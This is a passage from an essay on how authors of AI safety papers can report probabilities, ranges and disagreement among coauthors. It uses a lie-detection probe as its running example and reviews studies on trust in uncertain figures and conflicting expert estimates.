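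None of this is a good reason to print only words. Readers who think an author's 0.60 is too exact or too hopeful can replace it with "about even", but they can't recover the 0.60 if the paper prints only "about even".

### How to print a credence of 0.30

Writing a credence as "0.30" suggests that the author considered 0.29 and 0.31 and rejected them. "About 30%" gives the same estimate without implying such precision, and most people forecast in round numbers. In the tournament, 49% of forecasts were multiples of ten percentage points and another 25% were other multiples of five.

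"About 30%" is a better choice than "about a third". A third is on the boundary between the IPCC's "unlikely" and "about as likely as not", and in a paper full of detection rates, a reader might take "about a third" as the share of lies that the probe will catch. The two phrases are nearly equal in accuracy, since if 0.30 is right, a reader who uses 0.333 instead adds only 0.001 to their expected Brier score.

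A range such as "15% to 50%" shows that the author isn't sure of her number, but a developer has to guess her best estimate. If it is 30%, a developer who takes the middle of the range will get 32.5%, which is close, but the middle won't always be. A range can also confuse people, because a probability already expresses uncertainty. She could avoid both problems by writing "about 30%, though I could be persuaded of anything from 15% to 50%". The range then describes how much her opinion might change, and readers will score only the 30%.

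Small probabilities need finer rounding. Rounding 2% to the nearest ten percentage points gives 0%, which would mean the probe has no chance of working. The author who gave a probability of 0.02 should write "about 2%" and add the range she finds reasonable, 1% to 5%.

### Trust in a number with a range

Authors may fear that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether it does in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). Participants read short news-style texts about figures such as UK unemployment. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

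The researchers combined the four online experiments and measured each effect in standard deviations.

| | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

An effect of −0.15 means that about 56% of people who saw no uncertainty trusted the number more than the average person who saw a range. If the range had no effect, the share would be 50%, which is only slightly lower. For the verbal statement, the share is about 71%.

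The fifth experiment took place on the live BBC News website. Some of its 1,531 participants read that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others read "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". People who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians behind it about as much as other readers did.

Numbers may have done better than words because a range limits how far off the figure could be. "Somewhat higher or lower" sets no such limit, and in the first experiment people who read that phrase thought the figure was much less certain than people who saw the range did. Adding the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but people didn't notice any uncertainty either. Readers could easily miss the uncertainty in the same way when a paper says its probe "may" generalise.

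In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues also found that halving or doubling a range hardly changed how uncertain readers thought the figure was. If this carries over to AI safety, readers may react in much the same way whether they are told that the probe caught "91% (88% to 94%)" of lies or "91% (75% to 98%)". Authors should therefore explain what a wide range means for a decision.

These experiments used figures that statisticians had already measured, so they are most relevant to the interval around the 91%. They are weaker evidence about a forecast based on personal judgement. The texts also presented a single view from one official source, whereas the five probe authors disagree.

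### When experts are vague and when they conflict

People often respond differently when advisers agree on an imprecise estimate than when they give precise estimates that conflict. For example, two advisers might both say that the chance of success is between 25% and 75%, or one might say 25% and the other 75%. A decision-maker who gives the advisers equal weight might reasonably use 50% in both cases.

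*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reports three studies in which people generally preferred two vague advisers who agreed over two precise advisers who disagreed. They also thought the conflicting advisers were less credible. Smithson suggests that disagreement makes people suspicious of the advisers and forces people to disagree with at least one of them.

The preference depended on the outcome. People were almost evenly split for bad outcomes, and they tended to prefer conflicting advisers when a good outcome was improbable, perhaps because they liked having one hopeful adviser. The probe's success is a good outcome with an average probability of 0.36, so some readers may prefer to see the individual numbers if they consider that low. But conflicting advisers lost credibility however Smithson framed the question.

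Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked American insurers to imagine covering 1,000 homes, each of which would cost $100,000 in claims if a flood, hurricane or fire damaged it. The insurers received estimates of the annual probability of damage from two risk-modelling firms. In one version, both firms estimated 1%. In another, both gave a range from 0.5% to 2%. In a third, one firm estimated 0.5% and the other estimated 2%.

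On average, insurers said they would charge 25% to 30% more for a one-year policy when the probability was uncertain. Most of this increase could come from averaging the possible probabilities rather than from a dislike of uncertainty. At a probability of 1%, the expected claim per home is $1,000. The average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer with no dislike of uncertainty might charge $1,250, which is 25% more.

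Conflict between experts had a modest effect on the prices insurers set, and the direction varied. Compared with a range the experts agreed on, conflicting estimates raised the price by 8.5% for floods and 13.9% for hurricanes but lowered it by 8.3% for fires. Cabantous and colleagues suggest that insurers have so much data on house fires that they see little ambiguity in the risk. Averaging can't explain why insurers priced vague and conflicting estimates differently, because both contained the same two numbers.

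Whether people compare vague and conflicting estimates directly may matter more. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* reports that when people chose between a small certain reward and a larger uncertain one, it made no difference whether the uncertainty came from a vague estimate or from conflicting ones. When they chose between a vague and a conflicting version of the same gamble, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting one. Someone who reads only the probe paper is closer to the first situation and may simply treat the five credences as a range from 0.02 to 0.60.

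Writing that range as a joint estimate, as in "we put the probability between 0.02 and 0.60", would mislead readers, because it makes a conflict look like agreement on a view that none of the five authors holds. The author who gave 0.02 would be surprised by success, while the author who gave 0.60 would be mildly surprised by failure.

Her near-certainty could also influence readers more than it should. *Aggregating imprecise or conflicting beliefs* (Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker, 2012) reports that when estimates conflict, people give extra weight to sources who express certainty. Printing her reason beside her number at least lets readers judge whether she deserves that weight.

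Giving a reason for the disagreement might also limit the damage to the team's credibility. Cabantous and colleagues expected insurers to blame an incompetent adviser when estimates conflicted, and the difficulty of the question when advisers gave the same vague estimate. If people do think this way, it should help to explain that the authors disagree about whether planted lies resemble real ones, because that shows readers what makes the question hard. Nobody seems to have tested such an explanation on readers of scientific papers.

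When experts describe their confidence in words, readers may learn that they disagree but not by how much. In January 2017, US intelligence agencies reported that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the previous year's election. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" in this, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". The report included a guide to probability terms, but as Friedman and colleagues point out, its main judgements used none of them. Readers couldn't tell whether the agencies' probabilities were close, such as 95% and 90%, or far apart, such as 95% and 60%.

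### Support, and disagreement that comes out later

The strongest warning against publishing dissent comes from Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), who found in *Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy* that even modest dissent among scientists lowers public support for such policy. Dang herself calls this finding worrying.

Readers can be right to support installing the probe less after seeing the disagreement. Someone who reads that the probe is "promising" might assume a 60% chance of success, and seeing the five credences would correct that. He is misled only if he reacts more strongly than the credences justify, for instance by treating one author's 0.02 as the whole team's view. To measure this overreaction, an experimenter could show some people the five credences and others only the mean of 0.36, then compare how many in each group would install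 the probe.

Defenders of disclosure reply that hiding disagreement damages trust more in the end, because people feel deceived when they find out. Dang cites the argument that if the IPCC conceals legitimate disagreement, climate denialists can use that against it. Anne Marthe van der Bles told the Nuffield Foundation that overconfident statistics "may produce negative sentiment if people end up feeling misled".

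This is plausible, but it is an argument and not an experimental result. It also depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose open disagreement costs a team an amount A of readers' trust, and hidden disagreement costs B if it comes out, which happens with probability r. Hiding it then costs more trust on average only when

r × B > A.

If discovery does five times as much damage as openness, r, the chance of discovery, must be above 20% for disclosure to be better for the team's reputation. For most papers it is probably far lower. Lewontin's reservations about his paper with Gould took decades to become public, and Horton learned of coauthors' disagreements only because he asked. A team that cared only about its reputation might therefore do well to keep quiet. The better reason to disclose is that a developer deciding whether to rely on the probe needs to know that one of the people who built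 it expects it to fail.

A large scandal could change this calculation. If a widely used safety method failed and readers learned that some of its authors had privately expected this, they might lose trust in other teams' papers too. A team that hid its doubts would then bear only part of the harm, so it would have too little reason to be open about them.

### Whether professionals read differently

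Most of these experiments used members of the public, while the readers of AI safety papers are mainly researchers, funders, developers and regulators. The best evidence on how experts read probability terms comes from *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022), which asked scientists contributing to IPCC reports what range of probabilities each term represented.

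Of the scientists' ranges, 50% fell within the IPCC's limits for "likely (high confidence)" and 42% for "very unlikely (high confidence)". In the 2009 study, the figures for volunteers who could look up the IPCC's table were 16% for "likely" and 8% for "very unlikely". The two studies used different sentences, so the comparison is rough, but expertise does seem to help. Even so, at least half of the scientists' ranges for each term fell outside the limits, although their job included using these terms.

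The scientists interpreted a term less accurately when "medium confidence" was added to it. Their ranges moved towards 50%, and only about a fifth were within the limits. Officially, confidence and likelihood are separate scales, but these readers combined them. A research team should probably not attach a confidence level to a probability and expect readers to treat the two separately.

Policymakers who misread a word may not notice, and so have no reason to object to it. Kennedy, for example, didn't ask what "a fair chance" meant. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped to draft an IPCC summary, told Verma, Howgego and Padma that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and that none had "raised any serious objection", but a lack of objections doesn't show that they understood.

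AI safety researchers have some advantages over all these readers. Many are used to seeing beliefs stated as percentages, and they are less likely than the public to think that "30%" was calculated. They can also check the experiment behind the number. Funders and regulators vary more in these respects, and a journalist may quote the paper to people who have never seen a belief stated as a percentage. Teams should therefore write for less experienced readers and put the number, its meaning and the reason for any disagreement in the same sentence.

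Professional readers may be worse off in one respect, because they make comparisons. A funder might compare two proposals, one from a team that reports its disagreement and one from a team that doesn't. People avoided conflict most strongly in this situation, so she may prefer the second team even if its members disagree just as much in private. No single team can fix this by writing more clearly. A conference could reduce the penalty by asking for authors' credences in every paper, since teams that reported disagreement would then no longer be competing with teams that hadn't been asked.
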